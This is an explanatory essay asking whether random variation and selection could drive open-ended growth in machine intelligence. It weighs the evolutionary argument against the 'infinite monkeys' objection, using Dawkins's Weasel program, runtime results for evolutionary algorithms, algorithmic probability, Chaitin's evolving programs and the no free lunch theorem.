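# Could Random Variation and Selection Drive Open-Ended Growth in Machine Intelligence? The Argument and the "Infinite Monkeys" Objection

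## What is the argument, and what is the monkey objection to it?

Evolutionary computation is a branch of computer science in which a machine solves problems by imitating natural selection. It makes many candidate solutions, tests them, keeps the better ones, then makes altered copies of those and tests the copies. Researchers have worked on the technique since the 1950s, mostly for modest purposes such as engineering design.

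Natural selection produced human intelligence without a designer or a plan. This has led some people to hope that a fast enough computer might evolve programs the same way, until they match human intelligence and then exceed it. The standard objection is that this resembles waiting for monkeys at typewriters to produce Shakespeare.

### How a program can evolve

Suppose someone wants to find a formula that turns 1 into 3, 2 into 7 and 3 into 13. A computer may use only x, the number 1, addition and multiplication. It writes down two formulas at random, x + 1 and x × x, and scores each by adding up how far its answers are from the correct ones. x + 1 gives 2, 3 and 4, a total error of 14, while x × x gives 1, 4 and 9, a total error of 9. The computer then tries changing x × x. Replacing the multiplication sign with a plus gives x + x, whose error is 11, so the computer discards it. Replacing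 one x with x + 1 gives x × (x + 1), whose error is only 3. The computer keeps that formula, tries more changes, and before long adds 1 to get x × (x + 1) + 1, which has no error.

This is genetic programming on a tiny scale: evolving programs by mutating and recombining their code and selecting on test results. The changes are the variation. Here the variation is blind, because the computer had no information about which changes were likely to help. A mathematician who noticed that the wanted numbers grow roughly like squares, and proposed changes accordingly, would supply informed variation. Selection is the keeping and discarding, and the scoring rule behind it is the fitness function. (Many writers say "genetic algorithm" for the whole family of methods, whether the thing evolving is a program or a list of numbers.)

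Selection in the example is cumulative. The computer reached the right formula by changing one that was already nearly right, whereas random search would draw each formula afresh and keep the best. The fitness function did not contain the formula, but it did contain three right answers that somebody had to supply.

A fitness landscape is a map on which each possible formula is a point, its score is the height of the ground, and formulas one change apart are neighbours. A formula may score higher than all its neighbours but far lower than another formula several changes away. Researchers call such a formula a local optimum, and a search that accepts only improvements gets stuck there.

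### The argument, premise by premise

The most careful version of the argument is by two writers on the long-term future of AI, Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*. They call it the argument from evolutionary algorithms:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If it did, then producing human intelligence is "non-hard" for evolutionary processes.
3. Computers will before long be fast enough to repeat, within a human timescale, as much cumulative optimisation as natural selection carried out in our ancestry.
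4. So people will before long be able to match some of evolution's results by running genetic algorithms, human-level intelligence among them.

Intelligence is "non-hard" to evolve if a smooth path of small improvements leads from the simplest nervous systems to brains like ours, in which case most planets with life end up with something of human intelligence. If it is hard, there is no such path, and evolution needed luck that might come to only one in 10^1000 planets with life. Our own existence does not by itself show which is true, since anyone able to ask the question must have evolved where intelligence arose, however rare that is.

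Premise 3 is about machines, and Shulman and Bostrom do not endorse it outright. They estimate that a straightforward rerun of evolution would remain out of reach even after another century of steady hardware progress, so the premise depends on searching far more efficiently than nature did. It also assumes a fitness function, which cumulative optimisation needs and hardware does not supply. In nature, some animals left more offspring than others, and this served as the fitness function, but a person evolving programs has to write one.

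The comparison with evolution dates from the beginning of the field. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) proposed programming a child's mind and then educating it, instead of programming an adult's. He did not expect to get the child machine right the first time, and he compared the successive attempts to evolution, with changes to the machine as mutations and the experimenter's judgement as natural selection. He hoped this process would be faster than natural evolution, partly because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can often think of a change to fix it. Much of the variation would therefore be informed rather than random.

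The roboticist Hans Moravec compared intelligence to flight in a 1976 passage that Shulman and Bostrom quote. Birds, bats and insects showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible long before people managed it, and animals with brains show the same about intelligence. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) reduced the argument to two premises: evolution produced human-level intelligence, and if evolution could do that, then we can too before long, because we have forethought and evolution had none.

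Moravec and Chalmers make a different claim from the four steps above. They argue that intelligence cannot be terribly hard to make if a process without foresight made it, and that engineers may use any method they like. Shulman and Bostrom separate this "argument from problem difficulty" from the argument about genetic algorithms. The distinction matters when weighing recent AI, because a capable system built by other means supports the belief that intelligence is not too hard to build, but not the belief that random changes and selection would have produced it.

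### Reaching human level and going beyond it

The four steps end at human-level intelligence, but a process could reach that level once and stop. Open-ended growth is a stronger idea because it requires the process to keep producing increasingly capable systems without levelling off.

It would go further with what Chalmers calls an extendible method, one that people can easily improve so that it yields more intelligent systems. Not every way of making a human-level mind is extendible. Ordinary reproduction makes human-level minds, but parents have no obvious way of improving it to get cleverer children. Copying a brain in software isn't extendible either, since past a certain point a more faithful copy is no more intelligent.

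Chalmers expects artificial evolution to be extendible, because whoever evolves a human-level program will soon be able to improve the algorithm and run it further. This is plausible, but it is an extra premise, and human evolution does little to support it because it shows only that evolution can reach human-level intelligence. The formula example shows one way the premise could fail. Once a formula has zero error, no change can improve its score, so selection no longer drives improvement. The same would be true of a population of programs that passed every item in a fixed set of tests of human ability. Somebody or something would have to keep supplying harder tests for progress to continue.

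Chalmers also considers other reasons growth might stop, such as a local optimum at about the human level. He thinks this unlikely because the space of possible minds has so many dimensions and paths through it, and because designers can spot a promising region some way off and go straight there, as well as make gradual improvements. The second reason requires foresight, so only the first applies to blind variation.

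Chalmers takes diminishing returns more seriously. If one generation brings a gain of 10 percent, the next 5, the next 2.5 and so on, growth never ends, but the total gain never exceeds about 21 percent. He replies that modest differences in design ability can have enormous effects. In his example, Turing could design a computer, while an average person would design nothing important. This reply is again about intelligent designers, because in his intelligence explosion each system designs a better one. That is a rather different process from random changes and selection, even if an evolutionary run produced the first system.

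### Where the typing monkeys come from

The monkey image comes from physics. In 1913 the French mathematician Émile Borel used it in writing about statistical mechanics, the theory that explains heat and the behaviour of gases by the random motion of molecules. He imagined a million monkeys typing ten hours a day. He said they were extremely unlikely to reproduce exactly the books of the world's richest libraries, but that even a brief violation of the laws of statistical mechanics was less likely still. The British astronomer Arthur Eddington used the same image in *The Nature of the Physical World* in 1928. He said an army of monkeys might write all the books in the British Museum, and that this was more likely than the molecules of a gas all returning to one half of their vessel.

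A monkey typing at random forever would produce any given text with probability 1, but Borel and Eddington used the image to illustrate an event that is possible in principle and will not happen in practice. The image suits a gas, because when most of the molecules happen to drift to the left, nothing keeps them there while the rest catch up. Programs under selection seem different, because selection can preserve partial successes, and the image by itself cannot show that they will do no better than the gas.

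People have used a similar image to argue for design since antiquity. Cicero remarked that letters thrown on the ground would never spell out a Roman epic. He was arguing against the atomists, who held that the world arose from chance collisions.

### The image turned against evolved software

The engineer Robert Marks applies the monkey objection to evolutionary computation. He thinks the technique is useful and sometimes clever, but he rejects the idea that it produces intelligence from nothing. He allows that, in theory, a search will find the best solution "given a fast enough computer and sufficient time". Yet he calls this the "myth" of the monkeys at a typewriter, because the whole universe lacks the resources to type out the King James Bible by chance.

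His positive case starts with boiling an egg. There are two ways to begin (cold water or boiling), eleven boiling times and three ways to cool the egg, which makes 66 recipes. A taster's rating of each egg out of 100 is the fitness function. A cook could try all 66 recipes, but nobody could try every combination of a hundred choices with ten options each. The searcher then needs information about where to look, such as chemistry or the habits of famous egg boilers. Even a little information helps. Typing common letters more often than rare ones makes Marks's sample sentence from Genesis more than 200,000 times as likely. He concludes that the programmer always puts such information in, and that evolutionary computation cannot produce more of it.

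Marks argues from within the intelligent design movement, whose members hold that living things show the work of an intelligent cause, and a reader may suspect that his target is Darwin as much as software. Even so, a good part of his argument is right. Search is hopeless in a large space if there is no structure to exploit, and a fitness function is information that somebody supplied. But his figures for the Bible apply to random search, in which the monkeys start every text afresh. A process that keeps partial improvements needs a separate calculation. A source of information also doesn't have to contain the answer. The egg taster must know what tastes good but doesn't need to know the recipe. In biology, on the usual account, the environment did the selecting.

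Steve Meyer (2016) puts the objection more bluntly in *Artificial Intelligence may not be so Intelligent*, a short column for the trade site The Robot Report. He imagines a program that types random characters until it produces "Let slip the dogs of War". He estimates that this would take more than a billion years at a million attempts a second, which understates the difficulty. He concludes that computers "are not smart, they are fast, and speed is not intelligence", and that something possible given infinite time may still never occur. Meyer also predicted that no computer would ever write a Shakespeare play, because there are no rules that capture human writing. Language models have since learned to write fluent prose, which makes his reason look weak, but they learned it from human text, so their success is not evidence that random typing would work.

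Several claims hide inside the monkey image, and they are worth pulling apart:

- The odds are hopeless. Good programs are so rare among possible programs that no realistic amount of luck will find one.
- Nothing in the process can recognise a good result. A monkey that typed *Hamlet* would not know it and would type straight on.
- More speed does not help. A faster computer only produces more rubbish per second.

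A person can hold any one of these views without the others. Meyer's thought experiment includes a second program that checks the output for anything resembling human language, so he is not denying that a machine could recognise a short sentence. Marks assumes that someone can taste and judge his eggs, and worries about the size of the search space. The odds depend on whether partial successes exist and can accumulate. Recognition depends on whether anyone can write a fitness function for the ability, which is easy for a formula and much harder for wisdom or scientific talent. Speed depends on how fast the difficulty of the next improvement grows compared with the supply of computing power.

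### An early quarrel over faster computers

The dispute over speed began well before Marks and Meyer. Moravec's *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence* (1976) drew a sceptical reply within the month, *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), preserved among the computer files of the AI pioneer John McCarthy. Its writer saw no guarantee that the AI ideas of the day would yield human-level intelligence even with a billion times the processing power, a thousand times more than Moravec thought necessary, but believed that existing computers could already reach human level if programmed well enough. In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* (1998), an online preview of a later book, Moravec estimated that computers' capacity was growing about ten million times as fast as nervous systems had grown during evolution.

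In 2000 and 2001, Jaron Lanier and Ray Kurzweil debated whether that growth would let software evolve. Their exchange remains the clearest early debate on the point. Lanier, a computer scientist and a pioneer of virtual reality, opened it with *One Half a Manifesto*, published on the website Edge. He thought a machine a million times faster than his own might be a cheap consumer product in about 30 years, and that it was not irrational to wonder whether such a machine could do what a brain does. But he argued that more than a decade of work around the world on Darwinian methods had produced some impressive isolated results and nothing that improved software in general, so he would not count on evolution to write code.

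Besides citing the record, Lanier gave three reasons for his view. He noted that evolution made marvellous feet, claws and fins but never the wheel; blind search can refine a design well but tends to get stuck at a local optimum. He also denied that faster processors bring proportionate gains, because many tasks take far more than twice as long when their size doubles. A program that indexed the files on his laptop took an hour on the machine he had owned ten years earlier and a whole night on his new one, which was faster in every respect. Finally, in every example he knew, the parts of a system that change quickly cannot change very much. Germs adapt quickly to a new drug, but they would still need a very long time to become owls.

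Even Kurzweil, an inventor and the best-known forecaster of superhuman machines, agreed in *One Half of an Argument* (2001) that anyone who simply set up a huge genetic algorithm and waited for human-level intelligence would see it get stuck. He called hardware "necessary but not sufficient". For the software, he planned to reverse-engineer the brain region by region, copying what evolution had already found. Genetic algorithms would be one ingredient, but he warned against treating them as an easy shortcut.

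Kurzweil and Lanier still disagreed about why software is slow and how much evolution had to find. Kurzweil blamed slow software on users who keep asking for more, and said faster machines would soon remove the delays if users froze their demands. That is a fair answer to the laptop story, but a weaker one for a search meant to find ever more intelligent programs, because the demand in such a search grows by design. He also thought Lanier had overestimated what evolution had to find. By his estimate, the human genome holds only about 23 million bytes of useful information after repetitions are removed, less than a word processor, and the brain's wiring largely organises itself from that recipe. This makes the target smaller than a finished brain, but it doesn't establish how many recipes of that length are any good.

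Their deepest disagreement was over pace. Lanier thought evolution was inherently slow. Kurzweil replied that it accelerates, because each stage brings more powerful methods for making the next. In his account, the first steps took billions of years, the main body plans tens of millions, and *Homo sapiens* hundreds of thousands, and then came technology. Lanier had already objected to curves of this sort in *Postscript Re: Ray Kurzweil* (2000). He saw evolution as a search that occasionally enters a small region and explores it at exponential speed until it reaches the region's limits. Dinosaurs, for example, grew larger and larger, but only up to a point. Lanier's argument is stronger, at least for blind evolution, because the steepest part of Kurzweil's curve consists of human inventions, which were proposed by people with ideas about what would work.

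About ten years later the computer scientist Nick Szabo, who had worked extensively with evolutionary algorithms, argued that the problem was the fitness function. To score an evolved circuit or mechanical device, a computer has to simulate it. The results can therefore be only as accurate as the simulation, and outside simple cases simulations are usually too incomplete to give useful results. Szabo pointed to John Koza, the leading figure in genetic programming, who by his count had found roughly twenty useful inventions in twenty years, largely in electronics, where simulation is easy. He expected steady improvement in fields that computers simulate well, much less elsewhere, and no runaway growth. He also doubted that evolution could produce a better evolutionary program, because the only way to score a new version is to run it.

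Szabo's doubt is narrower than the monkey objection and harder to answer. He granted that selection works where a good test exists. Software is a partial exception to his rule, since one can test a sorting program by running it rather than simulating it. But general intelligence would include dealing with people, materials and places, and to test those skills a computer must either simulate the world well or wait for results from the real one.

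## How does selection change the odds of random typing?

Arithmetic can settle the objection's claim about odds, at least for text. In *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986), the biologist Richard Dawkins reduced the monkey's task from typing the complete works of Shakespeare to typing one line of *Hamlet*, METHINKS IT IS LIKE A WEASEL. The line has 28 characters, including spaces, and his imaginary typewriter has 27 keys, one for each capital letter and a space bar.

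### The theorem and its finite version

According to the infinite monkey theorem, endless random typing produces any given text with probability 1. We can prove this for Dawkins's line by cutting the monkey's output into blocks of 28 characters. Each block has the same small chance, p, of matching the line, and no block affects any other. The chance that none of the first n blocks matches is therefore (1 − p)^n. Since 1 − p is less than 1, this shrinks towards zero as n grows, however small p is.

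The proof works for any p above zero, so it can't be used to estimate the wait. Here p is 1 in 27^28, or about 1 in 1.2 × 10^40. A computer trying a million lines a second would need about 4 × 10^26 years on average, nearly 30 million billion times the age of the universe.

A faster computer barely helps. Each extra character multiplies the work by 27, so a machine a million times faster can manage only about four more characters in the same time (log(10^6)/log(27) ≈ 4.2). In a year, the first computer could expect to produce METHINKS and the space after it, and the faster one METHINKS IT I.

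Woodcock and Falletta (2024), in *A numerical evaluation of the Finite Monkeys Theorem*, calculated what a limited number of monkeys could type in a limited time. They assumed that the typists are chimpanzees and that each presses one of 30 keys every second for a working life of a billion seconds (just over 30 years). They held the population at its present 200,000 or so and gave it 10^100 years, their figure for the time until the heat death of the universe. Each monkey must press about K^L/M keys before one of them succeeds, where K is the number of keys, L is the number of characters in the text and M is the number of monkeys. Doubling the number of monkeys halves the key presses each must make, but adding one character to the text multiplies them by K.

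On these assumptions, a single chimpanzee has about a 5 percent chance of typing "Bananas" before it dies. The chance that any chimpanzee now alive would type "I chimp, therefore I am", which has 23 characters, is about 2 in 10^20, although a population that lasted until the end of the universe would almost certainly type it. Even that population would have only about a 6 in 10^15,043 chance of typing *Curious George*, a children's book of about 1,800 words. Typing Shakespeare's works would take about 10^7,448,366 keystrokes. The population could make about 6 × 10^112 keystrokes before the universe ends, enough to produce one particular text of about 76 characters once on average.

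Woodcock and Falletta conclude that the Infinite Monkeys Theorem misleads people about a finite universe, and they are plainly right about random typing. But in their model, a chimpanzee that gets 22 of the 23 characters right is no more likely to succeed on its next attempt than one that gets none right.

### Weasel, step by step

Dawkins then wrote a program, Weasel, in which near misses count. Elsberry, in *The “Weasel” Saga*, sets out the procedure, which comes to this:

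1. Type 28 random characters. This string is the first parent.
2. Copy the parent many times, with a small chance at each character of typing a random one instead.
3. Count how many characters in each copy match the target line in the right place.
4. If a copy matches in all 28 places, stop.
5. Otherwise, make the best copy the new parent and go back to step 2.

Dawkins reported three runs, which reached the line in 43, 64 and 41 generations. He gave neither the number of copies nor the mutation rate. Elsberry wrote his own version with 250 copies in each generation and a 1 in 27 chance of retyping each character. His sample run also took 41 generations:

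| Generation | Characters right | Best copy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | WAPXSPETTBEOUSRCUE AEDT BJPH |
| 10 | 10 | WATXSPKT BE USRCGEEAALWEBSYX |
| 20 | 20 | WATHIOKT BT IS LIEE A WEWSVL |
| 30 | 25 | WETHINKS IT IS LIKE A WEWSVL |
| 41 | 28 | METHINKS IT IS LIKE A WEASEL |

The run tested 10,250 strings, while random typing needs about 1.2 × 10^40, so keeping near misses cuts the number of attempts by a factor of more than 10^36. By comparison, Dawkins's program became about 160 times as fast when he rewrote it in a faster language, which reduced its running time from half an hour to 11 seconds.

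The program does not protect letters that are already right. Elsberry gives a formula for the average change in the number of right characters when a parent is copied once. If the parent has C right characters and the mutation rate is μ, the formula simplifies to μ(28/27 − C). This is negative when two or more characters are right, so the average copy is then worse than its parent. At 20 right characters, the average copy in Elsberry's version loses about 0.7 of a character.

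Such losses don't stop progress because the program keeps the best copy and discards the rest. Roughly 90 of the 250 copies are identical to their parent, so the next parent is almost never worse than the last one, and the program can advance even if better copies appear only occasionally. When one character is still wrong, about one copy in 1,900 corrects it without spoiling another, which gives each generation about a 12 percent chance of getting every character right. Progress therefore slows towards the end. In the sample run, the first 20 characters took 18 generations and the last eight took 23.

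Raising the mutation rate to 1 turns Weasel back into random typing, because the program then retypes every character of every copy. It still picks the best copy each time, but the next copies inherit nothing from it.

### How much partial credit is worth

Computer scientists have proved general results of this kind for strings of bits (0s and 1s). The simplest method they study is the (1+1) evolutionary algorithm, which has one parent and one copy. It starts with a random string of n bits as the parent. At each trial it copies the parent, flipping each bit with probability 1/n, and replaces the parent with the copy if the copy scores at least as well.

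Lehre and Oliveto (2017), in *Theoretical Analysis of Stochastic Search Algorithms*, describe two scoring rules at opposite extremes. OneMax counts the 1s in a string of bits, so each correct bit raises the score. Needle gives a score of 1 to the string made up entirely of 1s and 0 to every other string.

The running time for OneMax takes only a few lines to work out. Suppose s bits are still wrong. A trial makes progress if it flips one of those bits and leaves all the others alone. The chance of flipping a particular bit is 1/n, and the chance of leaving the other n − 1 alone is (1 − 1/n)^(n−1), which is never less than 1/e, or about 0.37. There are s wrong bits that would do, so the chance of progress is at least s/(en), and the average wait is at most en/s trials. *Theory of Stochastic Drift* (2024) builds its proof on the same bound. Adding up the waits, from s = n down to s = 1, gives

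en(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n), which grows like en ln n.

For 100 bits, en ln n is about 1,250 trials. *Towards a More Practice-Aware Runtime Analysis of Evolutionary Algorithms* (2018) gives a more precise formula, en ln n − 1.8925n + (e/2) ln n + 0.5978, which yields an average of about 1,070. This average is lower largely because a random starting string already has about half its bits right.

Under Needle, all the wrong strings get the same score, so a failed trial gives no clue about where to look next. If every string is equally likely to be the winning one, every search method needs to try about half of them on average, according to *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (2016). For 100 bits that is 2^99, or about 6 × 10^29. The mutate-and-keep algorithm needs on the order of 2^100, because it keeps no record of the strings it has tried. At a billion trials a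 second, even 2^99 trials would take more than a thousand times the age of the universe.

Partial credit also changes how much a faster computer helps. With a million times as many trials, a Needle search can handle 20 more bits. The same increase takes a OneMax search from 100 bits to about 27 million, although each trial on a string that long would also take more computation. The complaint that a faster computer only produces more rubbish per second therefore applies to Needle but not to OneMax.

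Lehre and Oliveto also analyse an intermediate case. Suppose the score of an n-bit string rises with each correct bit until only m bits are wrong. Those m bits must then all change in the same trial, because fixing only some of them lowers the score. This last step takes between n^m and en^m trials on average. In a 100-bit string, it takes between 10,000 and 27,000 trials if two bits remain, at least 10 billion if five remain, and at least 10^20 if ten remain. Each additional bit multiplies the number of trials by about 100, so a million times as many trials is enough for only three more bits. Selection can thus solve nearly all of a problem quickly and then do little better than random typing on the rest.

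### What Weasel does not show

Weasel shows that random changes need not be as hopeless as random typing. It does not show that they can discover anything, because the program contains the target line from the start. Marks's complaint about the programmer therefore applies fully to Weasel, though it did not apply fully to the formula example.

Dawkins warned that the model was misleading in judging each generation by its resemblance to a distant target, whereas evolution has no long-term goal and selects only for short-term survival and reproduction. In a later book, *Climbing Mount Improbable*, he offered other people's simulations of spider webs as more realistic. These scored webs by how many flies they caught, and they produced a range of webs like those in nature without a particular web as the target.

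Weasel's other simplification, which matters more for software, is that it scores each letter independently of its neighbours. A single change can always fix a wrong letter, so the search cannot get stuck at a local optimum. The meaning of a sentence does not build up letter by letter. In generation 30 of Dawkins's first run, the best string was METHINGS IT ISWLIKE B WECSEL, which has 24 of its 28 characters right but is still nonsense to anyone who doesn't know the target. A judge of good English could not have guided the search from its random start, because the early strings would all have seemed equally bad. Experiments on programs are needed to show whether partly correct programs can earn any more credit than partly correct sentences.

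### Monkeys who type programs

Another reply to the monkey objection doesn't rely on selection. In this version, the monkey types random programs into a computer, which runs them. The chance that a randomly typed program produces a given output is the output's algorithmic probability, an idea Ray Solomonoff introduced in the 1960s.

If the monkey types bits, its chance of typing one particular program of |p| bits is 2^−|p|. The algorithmic probability of an output x is the sum of these chances over all the programs that produce it:

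P(x) = sum of 2^−|p| over every program p that outputs x and stops.

The definition uses a language in which each program marks its own end, so the probabilities can't add up to more than 1. Short programs contribute far more to the sum than long ones, so P(x) equals 2^−K(x) up to a constant factor, where K(x) is the length in bits of the shortest program for x. The factor depends on the programming language but not on x.

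Hernández-Orozco, Kiani and Zenil (2017), in *Algorithmically probable mutations reproduce aspects of evolution*, use pi to illustrate the difference between typing digits at random and typing programs at random. A monkey typing binary digits has a 1 in 2^n chance of getting the first n digits of pi, and that chance halves with each added digit. A monkey typing programs only has to type a short formula that can generate any number of digits, plus an instruction for when to stop, so its chances hardly fall as n grows.

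Typing programs instead of text does little to improve the odds of producing Dawkins's line. The line has no obvious pattern, so the shortest program for it probably contains the line itself, at about 133 bits, plus an instruction to print it. If the target is the same line repeated a million times, a monkey typing text has about 1 chance in 10^40,000,000 of producing it, but a monkey typing programs has to type the line only once, along with a loop and the number of repetitions, which might add a few dozen bits. A random program is therefore more likely to produce a regular output than an irregular one of the same length, because a short program can describe a pattern once and apply it many times.

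This reply helps only with things that short programs can produce. Every extra bit in the shortest program halves the chance of typing it, so the odds still fall exponentially, but with the length of the program instead of the length of the text. A monkey would type a particular 1,000-bit (125-byte) program about once in 10^301 attempts. A computer a million times faster could reach programs only 20 bits longer.

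A monkey would type one particular recipe as long as Kurzweil's 23-million-byte genome about once in 10^55,000,000 attempts. Even a recipe for a mind this short is therefore too long to find by random typing alone, unless an enormous number of other recipes would also work.

### Chaitin's evolving programs

The two replies can work together if selection acts on programs and the mutations are themselves random programs. Gregory Chaitin built such a model in *To a Mathematical Theory of Evolution and Biological Creativity* (2010). He had helped found algorithmic information theory, the branch of mathematics that studies shortest programs, and he wanted a version of Darwin's theory in which he could prove theorems.

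Each "organism" in the model is a program that computes a whole number, and a larger number means higher fitness. Fitness has no maximum, since there is always a larger number. A mutation is a program that takes the current organism as input and outputs a new one, and a mutation n bits long has probability 2^−n. The new organism replaces the old one if its number is larger.

Chaitin set as a milestone the largest number that any program of up to N bits can name. He then compared three ways of reaching it:

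| How the mutations come about | Mutations needed | For N = 100, ignoring constants and logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive search, starting from scratch each time | about 2^N | 10^30 |
| Random mutations, keeping each improvement | about N^2 | 10,000 |
| A designer picks them in a good order | about N | 100 |

The proof depends on a number that Chaitin calls Ω, the probability that a randomly typed program eventually stops. Anyone who knew the first N bits of Ω could work out which programs of up to N bits stop, and so find the largest number that any of them outputs. Chaitin therefore follows organisms that contain an estimate of Ω. Such an organism keeps listing programs that stop, until their combined probability reaches its estimate, and then outputs how many it has listed. A higher estimate takes more programs to reach, so the output is larger. If the estimate is higher than Ω,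 the organism runs forever and is useless.

The important mutations add 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on to the estimate of Ω. A designer tries them in that order and keeps each one that does not push the estimate above Ω. Each trial settles one more bit of Ω, so N bits take about N trials.

When mutations are random, the right one takes longer to appear, but not exponentially longer. The mutation that adds 1/2^k has to specify little more than the number k, which takes about log k bits, so it appears about once in every k trials (again ignoring logarithms). The first N of these mutations therefore take on the order of N^2 trials in total. Mutations that arrive out of order do no harm, because a mutated organism replaces its predecessor only if its number is larger.

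This result counts against the view that blind variation must behave like exhaustive search, but it depends on two generous assumptions. The first is that a single mutation can run the whole organism and use the result to build a new one, which is far more than a misprint can do. In Chaitin's earlier model, mutations changed only a few neighbouring bits, and he could not show that improvements would accumulate.

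The other assumption is a test that always reveals whether a program will stop. Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this in every case, so no real computer could run Chaitin's model as it stands. The model needs the test both to compare the fitness of two organisms and to throw out mutations that would run forever. Chaitin considers the first use fair and the second "questionable". Even the first use makes the fitness function extraordinary, because it evaluates every candidate correctly and so provides the partial credit that the N^2 result needs.

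A later version weakens this objection. *Emergence and algorithmic information dynamics of systems and observers* (2021) reports that Abrahão limited the programs' running time and still found that reaching n bits of complexity takes only about n^2(log n)^2 random mutations. But that figure leaves out the computation needed to test the mutations.

Chaitin's model is also one of the few in which evolution has been proved never to level off. *Undecidability and Irreducibility Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution and Emergence* (2016) shows that it meets a formal definition of open-ended evolution. Hernández-Orozco and colleagues add that no decidable system with computable dynamics can meet this definition. Roughly, a computer could not both run such a system and check its progress. Chaitin's result therefore does not directly support hopes of open-ended growth on a real machine, though the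 definition may be too strict to settle what ordinary software can do.

### Mutations that favour simple results

Computers can only approximate algorithmic probability, because no program can find the shortest program for every output. Hernández-Orozco and colleagues tested whether an approximation would still speed up evolution. In what was essentially Weasel with a two-letter alphabet, they evolved square grids of 0s and 1s towards a known target, scoring each grid by the number of cells that differed from it.

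In one version of the search, every mutation was equally likely. The other version favoured mutations that left the grid simpler, meaning that a shorter program could produce it. The researchers estimated simplicity from a table of the patterns that a large set of very small programs produce, treating the most frequent patterns as the simplest.

The target grids described networks, with a 1 wherever two points had a link. These are the average numbers of steps when each mutation changed one cell:

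| Target | All mutations equally likely | Simpler results favoured |
|---|---|---|
| Every point linked to every other | 216 | 76 |
| Points linked in a square lattice | 216 | 163 |
| One central point linked to all the rest | 217 | 173 |
| ERBB, a network of interacting proteins in cells | 1,223 | 1,722 |

Favouring simplicity gave a larger advantage on the simplest target when a mutation could change two cells at once. The search then took 68 steps, compared with 1,828 for the search with equal chances. On random targets, which have no pattern to find, the search with equal chances tended to be faster.

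For ERBB, the only biological network in the table, which helps control cell division, the preference for simplicity made the search about 40 percent slower. The researchers attribute this to regular patterns that did not belong in the target, because once such a pattern formed, most of the likely mutations preserved it. They then confined each mutation to a small, randomly chosen block of the grid and judged simplicity only within that block. The average fell to 979 steps, about 20 percent fewer than when all mutations were equally likely. The result is encouraging, but they devised the change to deal with a problem they had already seen and tested it on only one biological network, so it is weak evidence about biology in general.

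The step counts also leave out the most demanding part of the computation, working out the probabilities, which Hernández-Orozco and colleagues assume takes no time. One set of runs on grids of 16 by 16 cells, with up to two changes per mutation, took more than 12 days on a single processor core. They estimated that allowing three changes would take nearly three years. They argue that evolution in nature would not require this computation, because physical processes already tend to produce simple patterns. That may be true, but evolving programs on a computer would require it.

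A search that prefers simple results in effect assumes that the target is simple. If that assumption is right, the search has some information about which changes are likely to help, though none about which cells are wrong, so its variation is no longer entirely blind. The assumption was wrong for random targets, and blind variation did better on them.

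## When does selection fail to find good programs?

Selection can act only on differences in score, so its effect depends on the fitness landscape. It speeds up a search when slightly better programs lie one change away from the current one. Otherwise it can be useless or even harmful.

### A slope, a trap and a plain

Take the eight strings of three bits, and let 111 be the best. A simple search starts from a random string, flips one randomly chosen bit at a time, and keeps each change unless it lowers the score. Here are three ways of scoring the strings:

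| Number of 1s in the string | Smooth slope | Deceptive slope | Flat plain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |

The search improves steadily on OneMax, where each additional 1 raises fitness, but on Needle every string except 111 has the same fitness, so the search wanders until it finds 111 by chance.

The deceptive slope rewards the search for moving away from the goal. A search that starts from a string with a single 1 climbs to 000 and stays there, because every flip from 000 lowers the score. Overall, three runs in four end at 000. With 20 bits, only about two runs in a million end at the right string. Random search would do better here because it would eventually draw the right string.

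Programs can present any of these landscapes. A sorting program can earn partial credit for each item it puts in the right place, while a program that must produce a password earns nothing for coming close. For a deceptive case, suppose that 1 patient in 100 has a disease and that a program's score is the share of patients it classifies correctly. A program that answers "healthy" every time scores 99 percent. A crude detector that finds half the cases, but raises a false alarm for one healthy patient in 20, scores about 95 percent. Selection discards the detector, although it is much closer to what the doctors want. They could fix this example with a better fitness function, but only because they can see the trap. (Novelty search, which ignores the score and rewards new behaviour, is one attempt to escape traps that nobody has seen.)

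### The no free lunch theorem

No search method does well on every landscape. David Wolpert and William Macready proved this in 1997 in their "no free lunch" theorem. *When and Why Metaheuristics Researchers Can Ignore "No Free Lunch" Theorems* (2019) explains that any two search methods perform equally well, by any measure of performance, when averaged over all possible fitness functions on a given search space. The theorem covers methods that never test the same candidate twice and that learn about the fitness function only by testing candidates. It assumes that every function counts equally in the average and that the numbers of candidates and possible scores are finite. Random search without repeats is one of the methods covered, so none of the others beats it on average.

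A space of three candidates is enough to show why. A, B and C are in a row, with B next to both A and C, and each scores either 0 or 1, so there are eight possible fitness functions. Two search methods each test two candidates, starting with A. The persistent method is somewhat like cumulative selection, because it tries A's neighbour B if A scores 1 and jumps to C if A scores 0. The contrary method jumps to C if A scores 1 and tries B if A scores 0.

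| True scores of A, B, C | Scores the persistent method finds | Scores the contrary method finds |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Both methods find each of the four possible pairs of scores exactly twice, so no measure based on those scores can tell them apart. In six of the eight cases, each method finds a candidate that scores 1. Among the four functions in which A scores 1, its neighbour B scores 1 in two and 0 in two. A good score at A therefore gives no information about B, so staying close to a success doesn't help.

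If we exclude the two functions in which B differs from both its neighbours (0, 1, 0 and 1, 0, 1), the persistent method succeeds in five of the remaining six cases and the contrary method in four. This advantage depends only on the assumption that neighbours tend to be alike, not on knowing which candidates are good.

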